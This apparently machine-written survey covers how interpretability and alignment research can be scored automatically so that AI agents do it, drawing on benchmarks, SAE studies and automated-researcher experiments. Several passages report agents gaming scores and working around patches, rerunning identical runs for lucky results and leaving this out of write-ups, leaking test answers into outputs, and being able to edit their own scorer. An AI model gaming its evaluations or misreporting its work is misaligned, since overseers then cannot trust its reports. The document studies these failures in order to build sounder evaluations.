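# Building interpretability evaluators so that AI agents can do the research

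## What an interpretability evaluator is

Interpretability is machine learning research that tries to explain what happens inside trained neural networks. Engineers choose a network's design and training procedure, but training sets the millions or billions of numbers that determine what the network does, and nobody can read those numbers the way a programmer reads code. Researchers study the network's internals because they hope to predict, check and control how it behaves.

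An interpretability evaluator is an automatic procedure that scores interpretability research. Interest in evaluators has grown because of research agents, which are AI systems that propose ideas, run experiments and revise them over many steps with little human help. Agents make fast progress when their work can be scored automatically, but most interpretability questions have no such score. The proposal is therefore to build evaluators first and then have agents do the research.

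### The basic vocabulary

One small task, indirect object identification (IOI), is enough to explain most of the vocabulary. Given the words "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the language model GPT-2 Small continues with "Mary".

While GPT-2 reads the sentence, each of its layers computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every word. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines a feature as a structure in the activations, often a direction, that goes with some concept and affects the model's behaviour when a researcher strengthens or weakens it. A plausible feature here would be "this name has already come up twice". Individual neurons often make poor features, because one neuron may respond to several unrelated concepts. A popular way to avoid this problem is to use a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a second network that approximates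 an activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few active features from a large dictionary, $x \approx \sum_j z_j d_j$, where each $d_j$ is a feature's direction and most of the strengths $z_j$ are zero.

A circuit is a set of model components that together carry out a behaviour. In 2022, Wang and colleagues described a circuit for IOI in GPT-2 Small that consists mainly of attention heads, which move information between word positions. Some early heads detect the repeated name, later heads suppress attention to it, and "name mover" heads such as head 9.9 copy the remaining name to the end of the sentence.

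Three tools help researchers find such an account. A probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a property from activations, such as which name occurs twice. If it succeeds, the information is present, though the model may never use it. Activation patching replaces one component's output with the output it gave on a different sentence, such as one in which Mary does the giving. If the answer flips from "Mary" to "John", that component matters. Steering adds a direction to the activations to change the model's behavior, for example to make it favor "John" regardless of the sentence.

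### What an evaluator scores

An evaluator is a procedure that scores an interpretability method, an explanation or an agent without a person judging each case. People still design the procedure and decide what counts as good. A language model that grades explanations and a script that compares numbers are both evaluators, but a panel of experts who read every write-up is not.

An interpretability evaluator can test a method, an explanation or an agent. For a method, such as a new SAE design, it tests whether the method helps across many models and inputs. For an explanation, such as "head 9.9 copies the name that occurs only once", it tests whether the explanation is correct. For an agent, it tests whether the agent could have found that explanation on its own.

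A good score on one of these can accompany failure on another, as happened with the IOI circuit. *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (Haklay, Prakash et al., 2026) tested a research agent built on Claude Opus 4.1 on the components of six circuits that humans had already analysed. The agent used activation patching and similar tools to work out what each component did, averaging about 14 tool calls per component. A judge model then compared its explanations with the published ones. The agent did well, though not consistently at the human level. But when the researchers asked Claude what it knew about the IOI circuit, it listed the heads and their roles, including head 9.9, without running any experiments. An explanation can therefore earn full marks while giving almost no evidence that the agent can do research.

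Claude never mentioned recognising the task in its transcripts, and most of its explanations avoided the published terminology. To test how much the agent relied on memory, Haklay and colleagues mixed scrambled results into the tool outputs. Accuracy fell sharply once the scrambled share passed 0.7, so the agent depended largely on its evidence. Below that level accuracy barely fell, which could be because the agent recalled the published findings or because the real signal survived the noise. The explanation scores alone could not have shown how much the agent relied on memory. They also could not distinguish the agent from a simpler system that read one fixed batch of results and ran no experiments of its own, since the two scored about the same.

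### Where the score comes from

A score needs something to compare against, and there are three main sources.

One kind of evaluator uses a planted answer. Somebody builds a rule, a feature or a flaw into a system, and the evaluator checks whether a method or agent finds it. In audits for hidden goals, for example, investigators look for an objective that trainers put into a model on purpose.

A downstream task is a checkable job outside interpretability, and the evaluator measures whether a method helps with it. For example, SAEBench, a benchmark for sparse autoencoders (SAEs), includes the task of removing a gender bias from a model. The evaluator needs to compare the method with a black-box baseline, which is the best result achievable using only the model's inputs and outputs. Otherwise, a method can seem useful for a task that didn't require examining the model's internals. When the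 real goal can't be tested directly, the evaluator has to use a proxy task on today's models.

An intrinsic metric scores an explanation using only the explanation and the model. Haklay and colleagues built one on the idea that two attention heads with the same function should be interchangeable. They swapped the weights of pairs of heads, measured how much the model's predictions changed, and gave high scores to groupings whose members could replace one another. Encouragingly, on a scale from −1 to 1, the experts' grouping of the IOI heads in GPT-2 scored 0.21, while random groupings averaged −0.28. But for the same task in Pythia-160M, a grouping's score had almost no correlation with how well it agreed with the experts' grouping, so the metric is a partial guide at best.

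Published human analyses also provide an answer key, but that key is itself a hypothesis. For example, one attention head in Pythia-160M had the published label "previous-token head", meaning that it attends to the token just before the current one. Haklay and colleagues checked the label on 150 text samples and found that the previous token got the most attention in only 42% of cases. An agent graded against this label would have lost marks for rejecting it, even though the rejection may have been correct.

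Evaluators are also easy to confuse with benchmarks and peer review. A benchmark is a fixed set of cases, usually with a scoring rule. An evaluator may use a benchmark, or it may generate new cases on every run, which makes answers much harder to memorise. In peer review, people read one piece of work at a time. They can notice that a question was not worth asking, which a scoring script will not do, but they are too slow for an agent to consult between experiments.

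### FIND and the early history

Researchers were calling for better tests before research agents existed. In 2017, Finale Doshi-Velez and Been Kim argued for a more rigorous science of interpretability. In the following years, researchers tested saliency maps, which mark the parts of an input that matter for a decision, against known object outlines. They also measured how closely units in vision networks matched concepts that humans had labelled. Once language models began to write the explanations, the tests were small. One project used 19 synthetic neuron puzzles and another used 54 known topics.

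Schwettmann, Rott Shaham and colleagues (2023) built *FIND* (Function Interpretation and Description) to do this at scale. It contains over 2,000 functions that imitate things researchers had found inside real networks. An interpreter may run each function on any input but may not look inside it. About a thousand functions take numbers and a thousand take strings of text. The rest are synthetic neural modules, in which a language model follows a hidden rule such as "respond to words about road transport" or "give the capital of a country, except in South America, where the answer is undefined". Some functions contain noise or a small corrupted region, and many combine two simpler functions.

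When the interpreter writes code, FIND tests it against the true function $f$. A numeric answer $g$ passes if its normalised error, $E[(f(x)-g(x))^2]/E[f(x)^2]$, is below 0.1, and a string answer must reproduce the true outputs exactly on test inputs. When the interpreter writes a description in words, a judge model uses it to tell the matching input–output pair from two decoys. Schwettmann and colleagues trained their own judge, partly because repeated calls to GPT-4 cost too much and partly because commercial models change or disappear.

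The best agent, which ran on GPT-4, failed to describe 48% of the functions adequately. It tended to get the overall behaviour right and miss local exceptions. Its success rate also depended heavily on the scoring rule. On string functions, it succeeded 23% of the time when its code was scored by exact match and 82% of the time when a judge model scored its descriptions, because the judge model was far more likely to accept a vague answer.

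In *AI agents help explain other AI systems*, Gordon (2024) reports Schwettmann's hope that FIND might drive general progress in interpretability, as clean tests with known answers had done for language models. But the agents never see activations, so FIND measures only how well they experiment on a closed box, which is one part of interpretability research. The hope had not come true by early 2025, when *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) still listed standard benchmarks with known answers among the field's open questions. In November 2026, Barez and colleagues named several newer benchmarks but still found no widely accepted standard.

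### Four requirements

Hill-climbing means improving a method by repeatedly testing changes against a score. An evaluator suited to this must be valid, detect improvements, take few resources to run, and be hard to exploit. In difficult cases, each requirement is harder to meet than it sounds.

Validity means that a higher score goes with more of what the researcher wants. Explained variance, the share of the variation in the activations that an SAE reproduces, has long looked like a natural score for SAEs. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (Korznikov, Galichin et al., 2026) tested it on artificial activations mixed from 3,200 known features, some common and most rare. Four SAE designs all reached about 71% explained variance, but three recovered only 7–9% of the features and the best recovered 43%. The SAEs had found the common features, which account for most of the variation, and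 missed nearly all the rare ones.

Other standard scores did little better on real language models. Korznikov and colleagues trained SAEs while holding some of their parts at or near random starting values. These partly random SAEs scored 0.87 for the interpretability of their features, against 0.90 for fully trained SAEs, and 0.73 against 0.72 on a test of targeted edits to the model. In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) randomised the language model instead of the SAE, and the scores were again similar in many settings. SAEs may still learn something, but we can't tell from these scores whether they do, and an agent that raised these scores might improve nothing of value.

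*Agentic-imodels* (2026) provides some evidence on the other side. In it, agents evolved data-interpretation tools to improve an automatic interpretability score, and the score on held-out tests correlated strongly with performance on downstream tasks. Establishing validity requires this sort of check, but the work leaves open whether a score from language models also measures what humans find understandable.

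Evaluators are hardest to make fast and inexpensive when the goal is human understanding. Barez and colleagues propose measuring how much more accurately people predict a model's behaviour with an explanation than without one. This is close to what we want from an explanation, but every data point needs human participants, and such studies are, according to the survey, slow, expensive and subjective. Evaluation can also require a lot of computing time. Each SAE in the experiments of Korznikov and colleagues took about 12 hours to train on one high-end GPU, so training a thousand candidate designs would occupy that GPU for about 500 days. Smaller models and shorter training runs reduce this time but make the results somewhat less valid.

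An evaluator also needs room for improvement between the score of a trivial approach and the best possible score. Some of FIND's tests leave too little. Guessing passes a third of the three-way matching tests, and in 2023 GPT-4 already scored 0.92 on factual relations when it started from a few helpful examples, so even a much better agent could gain at most 0.08 there. Other tests don't register progress by weak agents. Llama-2 agents scored 0 or 0.01 on the numeric functions, where a near miss counts as zero, so the score doesn't show whether a weak agent is getting closer. Reporting the error itself would fix this.

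The last requirement is that the evaluator withstand hard optimisation. Under Goodhart's law, a measure that people optimise hard tends to stop tracking what they chose it to measure. The usual wording is "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025) traces the idea from a remark by the economist Charles Goodhart about monetary policy, through a rewording by Keith Hoskin, to Marilyn Strathern, who popularised it.

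*Embedded Agency* (2019) sets out four mechanisms behind the law, following Manheim and Garrabrant, and each has a plausible counterpart in interpretability:

- Regressional: the score is an imperfect guide, so the top entry is partly lucky. An SAE design wins because of a fortunate random seed.
- Extremal: optimisation leaves the range in which score and goal went together. Explained variance may track quality among ordinary SAEs and lose touch with it among extreme ones.
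- Causal: the score accompanies the goal without producing it. Rewriting feature labels in clearer English raises a readability score and leaves the features as they were.
- Adversarial: something with its own target exploits the score. An agent finds wording that the judge model likes.

These weaknesses are often tolerable when a person submits ten attempts, but not when an agent submits thousands. Even by luck alone, more attempts produce a higher top score. If every attempt is equally good and the score adds normally distributed noise, the highest-scoring of ten attempts will look about 1.5 standard deviations better than it is, and the highest-scoring of 10,000 about 3.9.

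Feedback can make this much worse, because an agent uses each score to choose its next attempt. With a test set of fixed size and attempts chosen in advance, the worst error grows only with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Blum and Hardt (2015), in *The Ladder*, show that on an ordinary competition leaderboard, where entrants react to their scores, it can grow with the square root of the number itself. Going from ten attempts to 10,000 doubles the error in the one case and multiplies it by about 32 in the other. Their remedy is to release a new score only when it beats the entrant's previous best by a clear margin. (These are worst cases. In the real competition that they examined, little overfitting had occurred, but its entrants were people, on a platform that limits how often anyone may resubmit.)

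Fresh test cases fix that problem, but they don't fix a scoring rule that is itself wrong. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) measured the effect of optimising against a flawed score, using models that score the quality of text. The researchers treated the scores of a large "gold" model as the true quality and trained smaller models to imitate them. They then generated $n$ answers, kept the one that the imitation scored highest, and looked up its gold score. The gold score followed $R = d(\alpha - \beta d)$, where $d = \sqrt{\log n - (n-1)/n}$ measures how hard one has optimised, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the imitation. As $d$ increases, the gold score rises, peaks at $d = \alpha/(2\beta)$, and then falls. Ten answers give a $d$ of about 1.2, a thousand give 2.4, and 60,000, the most the researchers tried, give 3.2. If the peak were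 at 2, someone who had generated ten answers would still benefit from generating more, while an agent that had generated a thousand would already be past the peak. Training the imitation on more data reduced the damage.

The scorer's errors determine whether quality falls or only lags behind the score. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) models a score as the goal plus an error. When the errors follow a normal distribution, Goodhart's law has only a weak effect. When extreme errors are common enough (a power law with a thicker tail than the goal's), the highest scores go with worse true results. A loophole in an automatic grader produces errors of this kind, because nearly every explanation is scored fairly but a rare one scores far higher than it deserves. If one attempt in a thousand hits the loophole by chance, a person who makes ten attempts has about a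 1% chance of hitting it, while an agent that makes 10,000 almost certainly will. The agent will then keep whatever scored so well.

Agents can also exploit an evaluator deliberately. *Aligning Autoresearch* (2026) studies research tasks in which the agent can read and modify the program that scores it. Because these tasks give the agent an opportunity to hack the scorer, the paper treats them as tests of integrity as well as skill.

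## The argument for building evaluators first, and what agents do with a score

The case for building evaluators first has four premises and a conclusion:

1. Agents make real progress on a research problem when they have a good score to improve.
2. Interpretability lacks such scores for most of its questions.
3. People can build these scores before the methods that the scores will judge exist.
4. Building them takes human work that must start early.
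5. Therefore, building evaluators deserves priority now.

If agents made little progress even with a good score, there would be no special reason to hurry to build evaluators, though evaluators would still help human researchers compare methods. Good scores are lacking. With SAEs, for example, an agent could raise several of the standard scores without finding better features.

The idea that we can score methods nobody has invented yet relies on the fact that answers can be much easier to check than to find. This was true of FIND because its makers had planted the answers. It is much less clear whether it also holds for questions whose answers nobody knows.

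The human work is mostly deciding what a score should reward and checking that it does. Agents can write an evaluator's code, but if they also decide what counts as success, someone still has to check that decision. How early the work must start depends on forecasts of when research will become automated. Even if all four premises hold, the conclusion also assumes that the researchers' time would not do more good elsewhere, for example in working on interpretability directly.

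### The weak-to-strong experiment

The best-known evidence that agents make progress when they have a score comes from alignment research, the attempt to make AI systems behave as people intend. *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (Wen, Qiu and colleagues, April 2026) reports an experiment at the AI company Anthropic on weak-to-strong supervision, the problem of training a strong model when the only available teacher is a weaker one. This problem stands in for a future in which people have to supervise AI systems more capable than themselves.

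The models had to judge which of two chat replies was better. A model with 0.5 billion parameters labelled the training examples, and a model with 4 billion parameters learned from those labels. The score was performance gap recovered (PGR), which measures how far the strong student gets beyond its weak teacher:

$$\text{PGR} = \frac{\text{student} - \text{teacher}}{\text{ceiling} - \text{teacher}}$$

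The ceiling is the strong model's performance when trained on the true labels. Suppose the teacher is right 60% of the time and the ceiling is 80%. A student that reaches 65% has recovered 5 of the 20 points, so its PGR is 0.25. A PGR of 0 means the student is no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means the weak labels worked as well as the true ones.

Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods and reached a PGR of 0.23. Nine agents running on Claude Opus 4.6 then worked for five days, or 800 agent-hours in total, and reached 0.97. Their work cost about $18,000 in computing and model fees. In the example above, the human result would be an accuracy of 64.6% and the agents' result would be 79.4%.

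Each agent worked in its own isolated environment. It proposed an idea, trained models, sent its predictions to a server that held the true labels, and got back a PGR. The agents also shared findings and code. The researchers gave each agent a different and deliberately vague starting direction. Without these directions, the agents soon converged on similar ideas and reached almost three times the human score instead of four. The agents also did worse when given a fixed workflow, because it pushed them into full training runs before they had tested an idea in a small experiment.

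One of the best methods, with a PGR of 0.93, used an interpretability tool. Without using labels, the agent trained a probe on the strong model's activations to find a direction that separated true answers from false ones. It then gave more weight to training examples on which the probe and the weak teacher agreed. Agents will evidently use interpretability methods when these raise a score, although here the probe only served to improve the training data.

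The comparison with humans favours the agents in some respects. The humans tuned methods from earlier papers, while the agents could invent their own. The agents could also request as many scores as they liked, so they were in effect tuning on the test set, which Blum and Hardt warn about. They also gamed the score in ways that none of the authors had predicted, and found new ways after the researchers patched the environment.

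Results on data the agents had not worked on are therefore better evidence. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026), a summary of the experiment, reports how the agents' two best methods performed when applied to judging mathematics and code. The best method had a PGR of 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline. The second-best reached 0.75 on mathematics but worsened performance on coding. It relied heavily on the strong model's own guesses before training, which are much weaker for code.

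The researchers also tried one of the better methods on Claude Sonnet 4, using Anthropic's production training system. It improved the result by 0.5 points, which was within the noise. They suspect this was partly due to their set-up, since they tried only one simple way of extracting the model's preferences. They also note that the agents' ideas tend to exploit features of the particular data and models they were developed on, which would also explain the coding result.

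Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in alignment research is moving from proposing and executing ideas to designing evaluations with scores that agents can improve without overfitting. This seems right for problems like theirs. But as Anthropic acknowledges, the researchers deliberately chose a problem that was "unusually well-suited to automation", and most alignment problems have no single objective measure of success.

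### Ten alignment failures

A follow-up, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, August 2026), tested much more thoroughly whether gains extend beyond the score. It covered ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful help). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 devised methods for training the problem out of a small open model. The agents had up to 48 hours, and each method was limited to about half an hour of training on one GPU.

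The score combined three to five benchmarks for each failure. For every benchmark, the evaluator calculated the method's improvement over the untrained model as a fraction of the largest improvement possible. A rise from 0.6 to 0.7 counted as a quarter, because a perfect result was 1.0. The score was the geometric mean of these fractions, which is zero if any benchmark fails to improve. A method that achieved 45% of the possible improvement on two benchmarks and none on a third would score zero, although its ordinary average would be 30%. This makes it harder to score well by exploiting the quirks of one test. That seems to matter, because when Chen and colleagues had agents improve a single benchmark, the results did not generalise.

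When the agents had several benchmarks to work with, the top method beat the untrained model on a benchmark they had never seen, for all ten failures. The researchers also ran multi-turn audits, in which another AI system invents new scenarios and tries to provoke the bad behaviour over up to five exchanges. The agents' methods reduced the behaviour for almost every failure and conversation length. They also worked on models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger than the ones the agents had used to develop them.

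Even with every resource, teams in two comparison runs on sycophancy closed only 23% and 29% of the gap. The evaluator rejected methods that clearly damaged the model's general abilities, but its test could only catch drops of more than about 11 to 13 points. The winning methods reduced instruction-following scores for all ten failures, and by 9.5 to 12 points for half of them. Each drop was within the margin of error, but drops in all ten are hard to attribute to chance, so the agents probably sacrificed some instruction-following ability, which the score barely protected.

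For comparison, 28 human researchers proposed 30 ideas for seven of the ten failures. All had worked on technical AI safety for at least a year and had published on at least one of the failures. Each had up to eight hours. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after 6.4 hours on average. Starting agents from human ideas did not improve their results.

The agents' lead is less impressive than it sounds because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, and Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The agents' result is also the best of roughly 150 scored methods per failure, so some of the lead is probably luck. The comparison does show that agents can test many plausible ideas cheaply. An agent cost about $4 an hour in model fees, while the researchers received $150.

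Cheating was less of a problem than in April. A monitor checked the code before each run, and a later review flagged 39 of the 1,601 methods. In most of them, the agent had rerun the same method to try for a higher score by chance. None of the 39 became a reported result, though Chen and colleagues note that the agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

Chen and colleagues also returned to production models, where the April trial had failed. They had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that had not yet been through most of its alignment training. In about 60 hours, the agent raised the model's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the released version. The winning solution used only about 2,400 examples. However, the agent was working to improve its score on the same kind of audit that produced the 65%,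 so this result doesn't show generalisation the way the held-out tests on small models do.

### When a score is not enough

Agents did much worse on InnovationEval, a test by the research group Epoch AI, although they again had a score. The test measures whether agents can match a recent human discovery that they have never read about (Owen and Bye, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, 2026). The discovery was Self-Distillation Policy Optimization (SDPO), a technique for training language models on tasks such as coding (*Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation*, 2026). Standard methods learn only from a single number per attempt, such as 1 if the code passed and 0 if it failed. SDPO also learns from feedback such as error messages, which contain more information about what went wrong.

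Agents using Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol each had 3,000 GPU-hours to develop a new technique that would beat a strong existing baseline. Fable 5's technique gave no improvement. Sol's achieved 35% of SDPO's gain on a generous assessment, but it made training much slower, and the figure fell to 15% at similar training times. Even this gain seems to have come from copying earlier methods. Both agents also repeated nearly identical training runs until they got a better result by chance. Fable 5 mentioned this only in passing in its write-up, and Sol left it out.

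Computing time can't explain why agents beat experienced researchers in August but fell so far short of one paper in October. In the August study, training 150 methods for half an hour each took about 75 GPU-hours per failure, a fortieth of what each agent had in InnovationEval.

The choice of human comparison partly explains the gap between the two results. Owen and Bye compared the agents with SDPO, a published success, and there is no record of how many human projects failed to produce anything as good. In August, selection favoured the agents, because the best of about 150 agent methods was compared with the best of about four human ideas per failure. I would expect the gap to shrink if the agents and the humans could choose from the same number of attempts.

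How well agents do also depends on the kind of idea a problem needs. *REE* (Xuan, 2026) gave agents 100 open-ended research problems from five areas of science, each with a score, a working starter solution and a 12-hour limit. Claude Opus 5.5 beat an established expert solution on 86% of the problems and GPT-6.1 Sol did so on 81%, on average within two hours. Their best solutions mostly adapted or combined existing methods from the field. The August agents did much the same. On sycophancy, for example, 98% of their methods followed the approach of one earlier paper. But InnovationEval required a new technique that would beat a strong baseline, and the agents made little progress with known methods.

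But agents that knew about SDPO also fell short, so a lack of new ideas isn't the whole explanation. GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 are newer models whose training data probably included the paper. Astra scored highest, with a method based on a partial reimplementation of SDPO. Fable 5.1 tried to implement SDPO and gave up after several negative experiments. Complicated methods often fail at first for reasons unrelated to the idea, and an agent can't tell from a low score whether to fix the code or abandon the approach.

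Agents seem to be better at choosing experiments when they don't have to implement them. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight AI research tasks while a separate, fixed agent wrote the code. The best human expert used 2.3 times as much compute as Claude Opus 5.5 needed to reach the same score (95% confidence interval 1.15 to 4.37).

These results may soon be out of date. In 2025, the best agent in *MLRC-Bench* closed only 9.3% of the gap between a baseline and the top human entries in machine learning competitions. In *RE-Bench* (Wijk, 2025), agents scored four times as high as human experts when both had two hours, but half as high when both had 32. The 15% from InnovationEval may already understate what agents can do, and the test can't simply be rerun on newer models, which have probably seen the answer.

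Without a score, agents have done worse still. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, published in July 2026, tested agents on the questions behind two unpublished conference papers, giving them six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents completed all of the engineering but made little progress on the questions, and the human authors rejected both of the papers the agents wrote. The agents misjudged what was worth publishing and were poor at abandoning approaches that weren't working. None of these studies gave agents the same problem with and without a score, so we can't tell how much of the difference is due to the score.

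The evidence supports a narrower version of the first premise. Agents make fast progress on a score when they can test many ideas using little time and compute, and when combining known methods can still improve it. The score also has to separate real gains from luck, or the agents will select lucky runs.

### Agents on interpretability problems

*Agentic-imodels*, from May 2026, applied this approach to an automatic interpretability score. The agents wrote regression models, which predict a number from a table of data, such as a house's price from its size and age. Each model had to print a description of itself. A language model then read only that description and answered questions about what the regression model would do. Given the description $y = 3a + 2b$, for example, it might have to work out the prediction when $a = 2$ and $b = 0$. The interpretability score was the share of questions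 it answered correctly.

In each round, an agent edited a model's code, measured the model's accuracy on 65 datasets and its interpretability on 43 questions, and used the results to choose what to try next. Nine runs produced 467 models, which the researchers then tested on 157 new questions. TabPFN, the most accurate of 16 standard models, scored 0.17 for interpretability. HingeEBM, one of the agents' models, was nearly as accurate and scored 0.71.

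Access to the new models also improved four data-analysis agents' scores on a separate benchmark by 8% to 73%, with the strongest agent gaining the least. Pointing the same agents to existing interpretability packages made little difference, so the prompt alone can't explain the improvement. Some of the evolved models' descriptions contained answers to the 43 development questions, but testing with new questions exposed most of this cheating.

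A description can also become easier to use by leaving things out. HingeEBM, for example, prints a single slope for each input but predicts with a more complicated curve. This simplification may be reasonable in data analysis, but it would be dangerous in an explanation that people rely on to find a model's hidden goals. The agents were also building new, transparent models, which is a different task from explaining an existing neural network.

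*SAEScientist-Bench* (Tan, He and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on an existing language model, Gemma-2-9B. Given a concept such as Portuguese text, an agent had to find the best match among an SAE's 131,072 features. The agent could write its own texts and see which features responded, but it never saw the final score while it worked. That score averaged three measurements: how prominently the feature responded to the concept, how well it distinguished the concept from similar material, and how strongly steering with it changed the model's output.

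The best agent scored 65.8 overall, against 85.6 for features chosen by experts. On distinguishing the concept, the best agent came close to the experts, with 92.9 against 98.9, but on steering the best result was 31.5 against 57.8. This may be because the agents' tool measured responses to text but didn't let them try steering, so they had no feedback on what they did worst. The lack of feedback doesn't explain everything, since the tool did show how prominently features responded, and the best agent still scored only 75 on that against the experts' 100. Agents also often misread their own measurements.

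*Letting Claude do autonomous research to improve SAEs* (Chanin, 2026) describes a more direct attempt at having agents do interpretability research. Chanin told Claude Opus 4.6 to improve SAEs on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark of artificial activations with about 16,000 known features, and left it to run overnight. The main measure was the F1 score, which is high when an SAE's features are active in the right cases and only in those. The best existing SAE scored 0.88, while probes trained with the true answers scored 0.97. Claude's SAE reached 0.95 by morning and, with occasional suggestions from Chanin, 0.97 within another day.

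Claude's most original contribution came from a 2010 paper that Chanin had never heard of. An ordinary SAE computes which features are active in one step. Claude adapted the paper's algorithm so that the SAE makes an initial estimate, reconstructs the activations from it, and uses the remaining error to correct the estimate. Several other improvements came from Chanin's hints or from options already in his code. Bussmann, who had run a similar experiment two weeks earlier, reported that his Claude agents had reached 0.989 with a different method, which switches off any active feature that isn't needed for the reconstruction.

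Neither Bussmann nor Chanin showed that the gains carry over to real language models. Bussmann had not tested his method on them. Chanin had tried, using SAEBench, but the correction method seemed to break at the setting that worked on the synthetic data, and with a gentler setting he couldn't distinguish its effect from noise. SAEBench's measures often gave conflicting results, and he estimates that testing a single change properly can easily cost more than $1,000. Training an SAE on the synthetic benchmark takes about 20 minutes on one GPU, which is why Claude could try so many ideas there.

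The known features did protect Claude from at least one mistake. With more than three rounds of corrections, the SAE explained more of the variance in the activations but tracked the known features less well. An agent trying to maximise explained variance would have kept the extra rounds.

Still, Chanin suspects that Claude fitted its improvements too closely to one synthetic model, and he planned to build a collection of such models with different properties. The August study offers some evidence that this would help, since methods developed on several benchmarks generalised and those developed on one did not. But variety only helps if some of the synthetic models resemble real networks in the ways that matter, and Chanin could not afford the tests on language models needed to check that.

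## Testbeds where the right answer was planted

Claude could improve sparse autoencoders overnight because someone had written the true features into the data. Researchers have planted answers in several other ways, some of which produce networks much closer to naturally trained ones. They usually know less of the right answer in the more realistic networks. For example, they know every step of the computation when a program has been compiled into a network's weights, but when a model has been trained to hide a goal, they know the goal but not how the model represents it.

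### Programs compiled into weights

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023) built Tracr, a compiler that turns a short program into the weights of a transformer, the type of network behind today's language models. The programs use RASP, a small language whose operations correspond to parts of a transformer. An operation that acts on each token separately becomes an MLP layer, and an operation that moves information between positions becomes an attention head.

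One example program computes, at each position, what fraction of the tokens so far are "x". For the input "xacx", the answers are 1, 1/2, 1/3 and 1/2. The first MLP layer of the compiled network marks each "x", giving 1, 0, 0, 1. The second attention layer averages these marks over the positions so far. The first attention layer and the second MLP layer do nothing, and are there only because Tracr always alternates attention and MLP layers.

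Suppose a circuit-finding method rates how much each component of this network matters: 0.1 for the first attention layer, 0.8 for the first MLP layer, 0.6 for the second attention layer and 0.7 for the second MLP layer. A common score for such ratings is the area under the ROC curve (AUROC). If each component inside the circuit is paired with each one outside it, AUROC is the share of pairs in which the method rates the inside component higher. Here the method orders three of the four pairs correctly but rates the idle second MLP layer above the second attention layer, so it scores 0.75. A perfect method would score 1, and random ratings would average 0.5.

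An agent would receive the weights and could run the network on any input. It could be asked for the program itself instead of the circuit. Thurnherr and Riesen (2024), in *Neural Decompiling of Tracr Transformers*, trained a model to do this. It reproduced the program exactly in just over 30% of test cases, but more than 70% of its programs were functionally equivalent to the original. Exact matching penalises harmless differences in how a program is written, while a test of equivalence can pass a program that reaches the right outputs by steps the network doesn't use.

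A compiler can produce new test cases with little effort, but compiled networks are very different from trained ones. Most of a compiled network's weights are zero, and each variable has its own dimension in the activations. Trained networks are thought to use superposition, which means they store more features than they have dimensions by letting the features' directions overlap.

Lindner and colleagues tried to introduce superposition by compressing the activations. The network that counts "x" tokens worked about as well with 6 dimensions as with its original 14. A compressed sorting network also reached almost perfect accuracy, but its layers' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.8 to the original's. It seemed to store each token's target position as a single number, whereas the compiled network had a separate slot for each position. Compression made the network more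 realistic, but the compiled program no longer described it entirely correctly.

### Networks trained to contain a circuit

*InterpBench* (Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues, 2024) instead trained networks from scratch, using the same operation as activation patching to force them to implement a chosen circuit. For example, the program that computes the fraction of "x" tokens gives a final answer of 1/2 on "xaxa". Replacing its marks with those from "aaaa", which are all zero, changes the answer to 0. During training, researchers make the same swap in the network component assigned to hold the marks, and penalise the network unless its answer also changes to 0.

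Components outside the circuit can still contribute to the output, so Gupta and colleagues swapped those components as well and penalised any change in the output. They trained their main networks until each one passed both tests on every validation example. InterpBench contains 86 small networks, of which 85 implement compiled programs and one implements a simplified version of the IOI circuit. An agent would receive a network with some attention heads that the circuit doesn't need, and would be scored on how well it identified the connections that the circuit uses.

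On the known circuits, ACDC, which tests connections by intervening on them, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns which components it can mask out. An earlier comparison, partly on circuits that humans had found by hand, had shown no significant difference between the two.

Some of ACDC's lead, however, may come from how the circuits were planted. Subnetwork probing relies on gradients, and Gupta and colleagues found that gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. But edge attribution patching with integrated gradients, which also relies on gradients, did about as well as ACDC. The answer key may also be slightly wrong. When the researchers set activations to zero instead of swapping them, components outside the circuit did affect the output, although zeroing is widely considered an unreliable test.

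### Activations with known features

For SAEs, researchers can skip the network and plant features directly in artificial activations. In SynthSAEBench, the benchmark that Claude worked on overnight, each activation vector is

$$a = \sum_i c_i d_i + b,$$

where the $d_i$ are the directions of 16,384 known features, $b$ is a constant, and all but about 34 of the strengths $c_i$ are zero on average. The vectors have only 768 dimensions, so the features must overlap. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, also arranged most of the features in trees. A "golden retriever" feature, for example, could be active only when "dog" was, and never together with "poodle".

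An agent can get as many activation vectors as it wants but never sees the true feature directions. Besides the F1 score, the benchmark measures how closely the SAE's feature directions match the true ones. It pairs each SAE feature with a different true feature, choosing the pairs that give the highest total similarity, and averages the similarities. An SAE whose features all matched true ones exactly would score 1.

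Matching pursuit SAEs choose features one at a time, each to explain what the previous ones left over. They explained the most variance of the SAEs tested but recovered the true features poorly. When Chanin and Garriga-Alonso squeezed the features into fewer dimensions, matching pursuit SAEs explained even more of the variance and recovered the features less well. The SAEs seem to have exploited chance overlaps between directions. On a real language model, where the true features are unknown, a researcher would have seen only the better reconstruction.

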